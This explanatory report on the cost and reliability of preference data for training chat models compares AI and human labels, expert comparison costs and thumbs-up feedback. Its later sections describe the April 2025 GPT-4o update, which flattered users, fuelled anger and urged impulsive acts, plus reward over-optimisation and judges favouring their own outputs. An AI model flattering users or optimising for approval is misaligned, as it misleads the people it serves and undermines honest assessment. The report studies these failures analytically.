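People then judged the chat models trained on each kind of label. For summaries and helpful conversation, the table shows how often they preferred these models' responses to those of a model trained only by imitation. For harmlessness, it shows the share of responses they considered harmless, which was 64% for the imitation model.

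| Task | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful conversation | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless conversation | 88% | 76% |

The labelling model did not have to be larger than the model in training. When the two were the same size, people still preferred the trained model's summaries 68% of the time. In another version, Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had the small labelling model score each new response from 1 to 10 during training. This avoids a reward model becoming outdated, and people preferred the resulting summaries 74% of the time.

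These tasks suited AI labels, since a reader needs no special knowledge to judge a summary of a Reddit post. The human labels for conversation were also a weak baseline, since they came from Anthropic's early comparisons, which were loosely checked. When Lee and colleagues combined human and AI labels, the result was no better than with human labels alone. A developer who pays for both presumably has to choose more carefully which comparisons to send to people.

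### Choosing which comparisons people should judge

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a way to make that selection. The team started with MultiPref, the dataset that Jha later reanalysed, which has labels from both people and GPT-4. They built different versions of the dataset, each using the human label for some comparisons and GPT-4's for the rest. They then trained reward models on these versions and scored them on RewardBench.

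For each mixture, they also counted how many of the comparisons judged by people had certain characteristics, such as a long prompt or two very similar responses. They then fitted a quadratic regression, which has the general form

$$\text{predicted score} = c + \sum_i a_i n_i + \sum_{i \le j} b_{ij}\, n_i n_j$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of human-judged comparisons with characteristic i, and fitting sets c and the values of a and b. The products in the last term let the benefit of human labels shrink as people judge more comparisons of the same kind, or depend on what else they judge. With this formula, the team could simulate many ways of dividing the labelling between people and models and pick the one with the highest predicted score, without training a reward model for each.

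The best mixture for MultiPref used human labels for about 37% of the comparisons and scored higher on RewardBench than the version labelled entirely by people. Miranda reports a similar pattern on other datasets, including HelpSteer2. So besides being cheaper, GPT-4's labels were more useful for training than human labels on some comparisons.

Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a person, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models. So a developer shouldn't automatically send the hardest comparisons to its existing annotators, because it would be paying for uninformative labels if they can't judge those comparisons either.

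The method has two weaknesses. Someone must first collect both kinds of label for thousands of comparisons, so the method saves money only if the same pattern holds for later data. It also learns what improves scores on a single test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 public reward models and found that an increase in RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently come with better results on seven newer tests.

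### Steering 40 million comparisons

Liu and colleagues, at the company Skywork AI, already had 40 million public pairs of responses with labels, often from other models, and wanted to know which labels to trust.

In the first stage, people and models worked through about a million pairs in eight rounds. The team called labels verified by people "gold" and labels from models "silver". In each round, they trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones, to find the kinds of comparison it got wrong. They then searched the unverified pairs for similar cases. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice in a gold pair, the number of similar pairs to retrieve was

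$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the leaking tap example, the reward model gave D only a 45% chance of beating A, so that pair would bring in eight similar ones. It was right about B and D with 69% confidence, which would bring in three, and about B and C with 82%, which would bring in two.

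A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs. The models' instructions included similar comparisons that people had already judged, so each human label could guide many model labels. Each model answered repeatedly. The team combined each model's answers, then combined the results across models to reduce the influence of any one model's bias.

The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair stayed. Otherwise the language models judged it again after being shown human-labelled examples. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified labels. They kept a pair if this model agreed with its original label and either the language models or the best reward model did too. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new labelling.

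In the end, 26 million pairs remained. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven tests, while the best earlier public model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding some of the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, evidently because many of those labels had been the wrong way round.

In an experiment on an earlier version of the collection, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs, but their reward model did not improve. About 290,000 of the curated pairs, however, were enough to beat the previous best public model.

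They also tested parts of the process separately, in the first round only. Letting language models filter the new pairs without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Adding human-labelled examples to the models' instructions raised it by another 0.9 points. Human filtering raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model.

A further experiment shows what made the human work valuable. The starting model scored 71.0.

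| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes written by a model on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, chatbots and a full checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators judged a different sample under each condition, and the choice of sample alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. People who only read the two responses may therefore have added nothing. The large gain came when they had to look up facts and have a model run the code, while remaining responsible for the final choice. Nvidia's instructions for HelpSteer3 forbade chatbots. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such a ban can make labels worse if annotators would otherwise use the chatbot to check a response and not just copy its verdict.

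### Where expert labels cost the most

Replacing people with models would save the most money where only specialists can judge, but the evidence for models is weakest there. The three judge models that Jha tested on MultiPref agreed with crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with experts, so a developer who checks a judge only against crowdworkers would overestimate how well it can replace an expert. Reversing the order of the responses also reversed the models' preference in 24% to 45% of comparisons.

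Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried a harder task in *TASTE*. They asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Nobody had carried out the proposed research, so the researchers' opinion was the only standard.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of preferences, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% among judgements in which someone felt strongly confident after discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points between the proposals, and limited how often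 any proposal could appear. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time on the 92 pairs that remained.

The researchers had 90 minutes to score the proposals for five questions and another 60 to discuss them. At that rate, four people need a total of 90 hours to work through 45 questions, or almost an hour of expert time for each pair in the test.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The others ranged from about 41% to levels that chance could explain. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of which model is better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests does not guarantee this kind of judgement.

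Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since it averaged 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. The instructions told both the models and the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. More AI labels would only reinforce this kind of bias, but the human labels made it possible to find and reduce it.

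A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Disagreeing with them also doesn't prove that a model has poor judgement. Baig and colleagues point to other tests of research judgement that use experimental results as the standard instead of experts' preferences. But for many specialist responses, such as legal advice, no experiment can settle which is better. A developer who wants a model to share experts' preferences on these responses still has to ask the experts.

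### What people still have to supply

The developer has to decide what "better" means and write that standard into the judge's instructions. In Baig and colleagues' recorded discussions, 21% of the disagreements arose because researchers weighted or combined a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A more capable judge can't resolve such a disagreement, because neither side has made a mistake.

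People also have to judge the cases that models get wrong, and they need enough time and help to do better than the models. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, a mistake that a short conversation can correct. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed search engines and working code. In both projects, a quick opinion from a qualified person would probably have been much less useful.

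Finally, people have to check the judge. A statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats AI labels as a substitute for human preferences, and asks how closely they match and how their bias affects the model trained on them. A developer can estimate the match by having people judge a random sample of the pairs that the model has labelled. If the true agreement rate is p and the sample contains n pairs, the margin of error is about

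$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an agreement rate of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points with 92 pairs and 2.7 with 1,000. The sample has to be random, because a sample of hard cases would make the judge look worse than it is. The developer should also look at which pairs the judge gets wrong, since a 75% agreement rate could hide a consistent preference for longer responses.

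The strongest economic argument for this approach is that the margin of error barely depends on how many pairs the model labels. At Lee and colleagues' prices, a million human labels would cost $670,000, while a million AI labels would cost $60,000, plus $670 for people to check 1,000 of them. For research proposals judged as carefully as those in *TASTE*, though, the same check would take about 1,000 hours of researchers' time.

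## Why long and specialist responses cost more to compare

Lee and colleagues priced a human comparison of two short summaries at 67 cents, while each test pair of research proposals in *TASTE* took almost an hour of expert time. Most of that gap comes from how much there is to read and check, and from how much the people able to check it charge. A developer can estimate the price of a comparison from four numbers:

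$$\text{price of a usable comparison} = \frac{\text{hourly price} \times \text{hours per judgement} \times \text{judgements per pair}}{\text{share of pairs kept}}$$

Suppose an annotator is paid $20 an hour and takes three minutes to compare a pair of responses, so each judgement costs $1. If the developer has three annotators judge every pair and keeps 80% of the pairs, each usable comparison costs $3.75.

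The hourly price is what the developer pays, so it includes the vendor's margin as well as the annotator's wage. The time covers reading the responses, checking their claims and deciding between them.

The cost rises in proportion to the number of judgements per pair. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model learns about as well from one judgement per pair as from several, so most developers need repeats only for a test set. If 5% of pairs get three judgements and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 judgements per pair.

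A developer pays as much for the pairs it discards as for the ones it keeps. Nvidia discarded 22% of the samples in its earlier HelpSteer2 data because the annotators had no overall preference, which raises the cost of each remaining sample by 28%. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the waste is greatest in a vendor's first batches, although vendors often sell those at a discount.

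The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as writing instructions and finding suitable people. These can be large for specialists. In one OpenAI project described below, fewer than one in ten applicants were chosen to write tasks, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

### Reading and checking

In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), a review of 190 studies, Marc Brysbaert put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, two 40-word summaries take about 20 seconds to read, and two 1,500-word answers take nearly 13 minutes. The annotator also has to read the prompt and any documents that came with it, and most people read a contract more slowly than a magazine article.

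Longer answers contain more claims to check. An annotator can often check a claim on an everyday subject with one quick search. A specialist claim may take even an expert several minutes, and experts charge more for their time.

The next table uses invented but plausible numbers to show how length and specialism together affect cost. Each response contains one claim worth checking for every 150 words. An everyday claim takes half a minute to check, a specialist claim takes two minutes, and the final decision takes one minute. The ordinary annotator costs $20 an hour and the specialist costs $95. The specialist's rate is the average that Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, claims to pay its contractors, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*.

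| Length of each response | Everyday subject | Specialist subject |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 3.3 minutes, $1.09 | 6.3 minutes, $9.91 |
| 1,500 words | 23.6 minutes, $7.87 | 53.6 minutes, $84.87 |

Making everyday responses ten times longer raises the price of comparing them about sevenfold, and moving short responses to a specialist subject raises it about ninefold. Doing both raises it 78-fold, which is more than seven times nine, because there are more claims to check and each one takes longer.

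Checking takes 40 of the 53.6 minutes in the most expensive case. A specialist who skipped it would finish in under 14 minutes and cost about $22, and the developer would still receive the same kind of record, a choice between two responses. Low prices for long specialist comparisons may therefore mean that the specialists did little checking.

### What comparisons have cost in practice

The cheapest measured comparisons come from Liu and colleagues, whose annotators at Skywork AI could use search engines and chatbots. Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team of fewer than 20 made 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months.

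Other developers may struggle to match those prices. If the pairs that cost 70 cents were the ones that took five minutes, the rate was only $8.40 an hour. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. For pairs with an objective answer, models had also checked each response in advance, so the annotator mostly had to read and decide.

The models' help seems to have improved the labels as well as saving time. When people relabelled the verified pairs without models, they matched the original labels on 81% of objective questions, compared with 87% for people working with models. However, the original annotators had also used models, which favours people working with models in this comparison.

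In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed people comparing long answers to demanding questions about a document, such as a news article or a research paper on AI. An ordinary choice between two answers took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, which would cost $2.33 at $20 an hour. People still agreed only moderately on which answer was better.

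*ExpertQA* (Malaviya et al., 2023) asked specialists to judge answers to questions from their own fields, one claim at a time. Each answer took 13.8 minutes, so comparing two would take almost half an hour. The models that wrote those answers are now obsolete, but specialists still have to look up doubtful claims in much the same way.

Specialists can also work quickly. The attorneys in *JudgmentBench*, who compared legal documents of deliberately different quality, took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, although the instructions allowed up to 20. That is enough time to read about 460 words at average speed. Each attorney compared the same three documents in all three pairs, so they had already seen both documents by the last pair. Yang and colleagues suggest the attorneys may also have saved time by favouring the longer document.

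The whole project, including the scoring with rubrics, took about 242 hours, which Yang and colleagues valued at $48,500. They used a rate of $1,000 an hour for attorneys at two large law firms and $125 for those recruited through a data company, Snorkel AI. The law firms' attorneys worked for free, so the total is not what the project paid. It also depends heavily on the higher rate. The two rates imply that the law firms contributed about 21 hours, which is 9% of the time but 43% of the value. A median comparison would cost $4 at the lower rate and $32 at the higher one.

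### An hour for one comparison

The slowest comparisons here come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work. It collected 1,320 tasks from people in 44 occupations and published 220 of them. The tasks require finished work, including spreadsheets, slides, design drawings and videos, and many come with files that the person or model has to use. Experts from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

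Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts had to read the request and the supplied files, examine both pieces of work and write a detailed justification. Judging was still much faster than doing the work. Other experts estimated that the 220 tasks would take a professional an average of 9.5 hours each.

For the main results, the researchers had each of seven models attempt every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison took an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to grade a single model.

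Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. If one had a preference and the other called a tie, that counted as half an agreement, so the figure is not quite comparable with the 73% typical of general annotators choosing between two chat responses. But more than an hour of an expert's time evidently did not produce unusually high agreement. One reason is that many of the choices were close. Experts judged the best model's work as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of cases. They agreed more often about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

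Patwardhan and colleagues list high cost as a limitation, and they built an automatic grader based on GPT-5 as a cheaper alternative. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If guessing gives about 50% agreement, the grader's agreement above chance was roughly three quarters of the experts'.

The grader agreed with experts less than average about work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own responses. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from the average because the grader could not judge them reliably. Some required internet access, and others required running software in languages the grader could not use. The researchers still recommend human experts as the main way to grade the work.

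The following table compares the measured times. Only the prices in the first row are estimates of what a project actually paid. Yang and colleagues assigned a value to their attorneys' time, and the other rows use the illustrative rates of $20 and $95.

| What people judged | Time per judgement | Hourly price | Price per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from public datasets (Liu and colleagues) | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | not given | $0.10 to $0.70 |
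| Two long answers about a document (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 7 minutes | $20 | $2.33 |
| Two legal documents (Yang and colleagues) | 1.9 minutes | $125 or $1,000 | $4 or $32 |
| One answer, claim by claim (Malaviya and colleagues) | 13.8 minutes | $95 | $22 |
| Two pieces of professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | over an hour | $95 | over $95 |

### The price of 10,000 comparisons

Ten thousand comparisons of long answers would cost about $23,300 if each took seven minutes at $20 an hour. Ten thousand comparisons of professional work would cost $950,000 if each took an hour at $95 an hour. The second set costs about 41 times as much because each comparison takes 8.6 times as long and each hour costs 4.75 times as much. Asking three experts about every pair, as OpenAI did, would raise the cost to $2.85 million.

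Slow comparisons can also arrive too late. Fifty specialists working 20 hours a week would need ten weeks to make 10,000 hour-long judgements, and Nie and colleagues' reward models went out of date within a month. A developer could hire more specialists to finish sooner, but would have to find, test and train them.

The price also affects how a developer should divide the work between people and models. Liu and colleagues give the example of a $50,000 budget, with human comparisons at 50 cents each and model labels at five cents. The money could buy 100,000 human comparisons, or 50,000 human comparisons and 500,000 model labels. But if a human comparison costs $95, half the budget buys only 263 of them. That may be enough to check a model's labels on one kind of task, but it is few to spread across law, medicine and engineering.

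### Ranking saves reading

When responses are long, a developer can save money by having an annotator rank several responses to the same prompt, which gives more information per reading. Ranking nine responses takes nine readings and gives 36 comparisons. If 36 different people each judged one of those pairs, they would need 72 readings in total. In general, ranking K responses takes K readings, while judging every pair separately takes K(K − 1), which is K − 1 times as many.

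If each response is 1,500 words long, one person can read all nine in about 57 minutes, while 36 people reading two each would take more than seven and a half hours in total. At $20 an hour, the reading costs $19 with one person and $151 with 36. Having one person rank all the responses saves even more when the prompt comes with long documents, because that person reads the documents only once, while each of the 36 people would have to read them.

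However, the 36 comparisons from a ranking contain less information than 36 separate judgements. Once the responses are in order, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. If B is better than D and D is better than A, then B must be better than A. Separate annotators might have disagreed about A and B, which would have shown the developer that the two were close in quality. One person's mistakes and tastes also affect the whole ranking, and an annotator who misreads the prompt could get most of the comparisons wrong.

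Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They estimate how many independent answers a group of related ones is worth with this formula:

$$\text{equivalent independent answers} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of related answers and ρ is the average correlation between them. For a ranking, m is 36 and ρ is the average correlation between the errors in its comparisons. If ρ is 0.1, the ranking gives as much information as eight independent comparisons, which would take 16 readings, so ranking still saves almost half the reading. If ρ is 0.2, it gives as much as four and a half comparisons, which would take nine readings, the same as the ranking, so there is no saving. This is only a rough guide, because a reward model learns more than just an average from the comparisons, but the apparent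 eightfold saving could be much smaller in practice.

Ranking long responses is also hard because the annotator has to remember the first response after almost an hour of reading the others. Short rankings avoid much of this difficulty. The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* ranked three responses at a time, which gives three comparisons from three readings instead of the six needed to judge each pair separately. The experts grading professional work for OpenAI could likewise rank more than two pieces at a time after studying the request and its files once.

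### Marking good and bad passages

An annotator who has spent seven minutes comparing two long answers usually knows much more than which one is better. For example, a plumber comparing advice about a leaking tap may notice that the better answer recommends the wrong washer. If the plumber can only record which answer is better, this error goes unrecorded, and training on that choice may even make the wrong recommendation more likely.

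CH-Wang and colleagues tested a way of keeping this information. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in each answer and ticked reasons from a list, then chose the better answer and briefly explained why. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per answer.

Choosing an answer and marking passages took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than choosing alone. The researchers think the difference was small because people already had to read both answers carefully and weigh their strengths and weaknesses to choose, so marking passages mostly meant recording what they had noticed.

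The small Llama model that had written the answers then corrected the disliked passages one at a time, from beginning to end. Each correction produced a new version of the answer, which the researchers treated as better than the previous one. One pair of answers therefore yielded about 10.4 training pairs: the annotator's choice plus 4.7 corrections to each answer. At $20 an hour, the price per training pair falls from $2.33 to about 24 cents.

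CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, and their results show why. They trained the Llama model on different kinds of pairs and asked people to compare the trained models' responses. The table gives the models' Elo ratings.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 1383 |
| Annotators' plain choices | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and fully corrected answer | 277 | 1612 |
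| Successive corrections, random selection | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive corrections, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The best model scored 169 points higher than the one trained on plain choices, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons against it. Most of this advantage remained when the researchers used only 277 of the corrections, so it came mainly from the kind of pair rather than the number of pairs. A correction changes one thing that an annotator disliked, while two separately sampled answers differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant.

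The ratings are imprecise because they come from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts. The true gap between the best model and the one trained on plain choices could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The researchers also used a small model and do not know whether the method would improve leading models.

Marking passages should be especially good value with specialists, because they are paid mostly for the time they spend understanding the answers. The extra 36 seconds would cost 95 cents at $95 an hour. But the method assumes that a model can fix what the specialist marked. A model that has invented a legal citation may replace it with another invented one, and the specialist would then have to check the correction too.

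### What specialists charge and what laboratories spend

Pay varies even more than time does. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train AI models, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. At $400 an hour, a comparison that takes an attorney one hour costs as much as 20 hours of work by an ordinary annotator paid $20 an hour.

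An attorney who trains models gives up time that clients would pay for. The attorney's price reflects this, so a developer has to compete with those clients even when the task doesn't need all of the attorney's expertise.

Some professionals earn even more, up to $1,000 an hour according to Advisor Perspectives' column *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (February 2026). The column also reports that Mercor alone pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths. Mercor's claimed average of $95 an hour suggests that rates near $1,000 are rare.

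The highest advertised rates are a poor guide to what most specialists are paid. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, listed work in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. Jobs in these fields vary, and some may need little expertise. But a developer estimating the price of a specialist comparison can easily be wrong by a factor of ten on the hourly rate alone.

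Developers who buy from a vendor usually commit to a whole contract. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. At the prices above, that would buy about 215,000 comparisons of long answers or 5,300 hour-long comparisons by specialists, before subtracting the vendor's margin and any discarded pairs.

Nobody has good statistics on how much AI laboratories spend on training data in total. *Feeding the machine* reports that investors and industry insiders gave The Verge rough estimates of more than $10 billion for 2025 and said that about five companies accounted for the vast majority. It also says that most of the recent improvements have come from training techniques that use smaller datasets made to order by experts, for which the companies pay premium prices.

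These estimates cover all the data that laboratories buy, including rubrics and worked examples, so spending on comparisons must be lower. But the largest companies could still afford many specialist judgements. If each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 had taken a specialist an hour at $95, they would have cost $133 million, or about 1% of the estimated total for 2025. The work would also have occupied 700 specialists full-time for a year.

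## Whether a thumbs-up measures quality

A careful specialist comparison costs $95 or more and user clicks are free, so a developer has good reason to ask how much it could learn from clicks. A count of thumbs can mislead, because satisfied users may not click and users may be satisfied for reasons other than the quality of the response.

Suppose a developer tests plain and warm answers on 10,000 users each. Plain answers satisfy 80% of users and warm ones satisfy 70%. But warmth makes satisfied users more likely to click thumbs up, so 1% of them do so on a warm answer, compared with 0.5% on a plain one. For both styles, 2% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down.

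| | Plain answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 40 | 70 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 40 | 60 |

The warm style satisfies 1,000 fewer people but gets more thumbs-up, 70 to 40. A larger share of its clicks are also positive, 54% to 50%. More data would not help, because having ten million users would only multiply every count in the table by the same factor.

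Counting only thumbs-down would rank the two styles correctly here because the example gives all dissatisfied users the same click rate. But if the warm style made dissatisfied users half as likely to click thumbs-down, it would get 30 thumbs-down, fewer than the plain style's 40.

Users can be satisfied with a wrong answer, so even a perfect count of satisfied users would not show how many answers were correct. Someone who asks about a leaking tap may click thumbs up before trying the advice, because it is clear and encouraging. If the advice names the wrong washer, the click stays in the log as a success.

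### Estimating quality from the few who click

Statisticians call data like these "missing not at random", because whether a rating exists depends on what the rating would have been. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), of the network equipment company Cisco, try to correct for this. If q is the share of satisfied users, and satisfied and dissatisfied users click at rates a and b, then

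$$\text{positive share of clicks} = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

In one cited deployed system, 34% of the feedback was positive although the true quality was estimated at 83%. The formula gives that result only if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The 83% estimate comes from an earlier description of the same correction method.

Part of the correction is to group conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of clicks. Suppose 90% of conversations are about homework and 10% are role-play, but each topic gets half the clicks. If 60% of the homework clicks and 90% of the role-play clicks are positive, then 75% of all clicks are positive. Weighting by conversations lowers that figure to 63%.

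Weighting by topic cannot correct for differences in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click within a topic. Forty thumbs-up could come from 8,000 satisfied users clicking at 0.5% or from 4,000 clicking at 1%, and the log would look the same. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add rough information about how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them.

A test of the method on a public dataset treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality and simulated which users would click. The plain average of the clicks was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. With the information about click rates, the error was 4 to 13 points, while similar statistical models without it were wrong by 22 to 33 points.

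Morandi and Viswanathan say that any developer can read this information from its logs. But the number of thumbs-down in a log depends on both how many users are unhappy and how readily unhappy users click. Asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied would be a safer way to separate the two, though it still would not show whether the model's answers were correct.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

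OpenAI learned how much this can matter when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "too sycophant-y and annoying".

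OpenAI watched early use of the model over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It gave more detail in a second explanation on 2 May. OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as changes to the model's memory of past conversations and fresher training data.

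Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that feedback from the thumbs buttons had probably amplified the shift. Semafor blamed the buttons more directly, but OpenAI never isolated their effect in either account.

Adding one reward can weaken another. Suppose the main reward gives an honest response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9.

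| Weight on thumbs | Honest response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The main reward is higher for honest answers in every row, but once thumbs-up feedback has more than 30% of the weight, training rewards flattery. Several small changes could have the same effect if each slightly reduced the main reward's weight. OpenAI has not published the reward weights it used.

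Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The results were good, but OpenAI's measures in these tests include thumbs, users' choices between two responses, and how much people use the product. If users reward flattery, a test that counts their thumbs will favour the flattering model for the same reason that training did.

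OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who assess models by talking to them, said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The company promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

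Neither account includes a promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. According to the second, this feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

It is unclear how new the practice was. The first account describes thumbs as one of the signals OpenAI uses to shape its models, while the second describes the thumbs reward as an addition. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can use feedback to find bad answers for its reward models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, without rewarding the chat model for predicted clicks.

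### Four biases in a model that predicts thumbs

Meta's report on its chat characters explains in more detail how thumbs can mislead a model trained to predict them. Nie and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether a user would click thumbs up, click thumbs down, react with a heart, write feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the thumbs-up and continuation predictions largely agreed with the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. But the researchers found four biases that made the predictors unsuitable as direct rewards.

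Users often click late in an exchange, so they rarely reward a character's clarifying question but may reward the concrete answer that follows. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore scores a long immediate answer above a useful question. If a user has a leaking tap, for example, asking what kind of tap it is might lead to much better advice, but the user would give the thumbs-up to the advice rather than the question.

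Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes. A predictor trained on these clicks learns to give such pleasantries high scores, as the predictor of hearts did in Meta's 2025 experiment. Nie and colleagues link this bias to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative clicks also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model that predicts these clicks can therefore do well on logged conversations by recognising what the user is doing, without learning what makes a response good. It can also rely on the user's mood in earlier turns, because someone who has enjoyed ten messages may well like the eleventh, whatever it contains.

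These last two biases may harm training indirectly. In one common form of reinforcement learning, which Meta also used, the chat model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. All the responses follow the same earlier conversation, so a bonus for a happy user or a popular activity raises every score equally and cancels out. The remaining differences in score depend on what the predictor has learned about the response itself, which may be little more than its length and politeness. A predictor can therefore be accurate on past clicks and still be a poor guide for training.

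Nie and colleagues used the predicted thumbs only to help select training examples. Meta's developers again trained the chat model to imitate the best of several sampled responses to each prompt, if its score was high enough. They chose the best response using the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, with extra scores predicting whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation.

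Selection limits how far a bad score can push the model in one round. If 1% of a model's responses include a needless goodbye, a group of eight responses will contain one less than 8% of the time, so even a score that always favoured goodbyes would select one in less than 8% of groups. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step makes the rewarded behaviour more common in the next set of samples. Repeated rounds of selection can also drift towards that behaviour, but developers can check the model between rounds.

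One of Meta's failures also influenced this decision, though it involved the reward models trained on comparisons. A reward model based on conversations with users scored responses from the twelfth version of the characters higher than those from the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, based on internal conversations, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the measure of how many people used the characters barely changed, and the measure of how much they used them fell by 2.9%.

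Meta discovered over-optimisation through a second reward model and a test on users. Annotators' comparisons evidently had not prevented it. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

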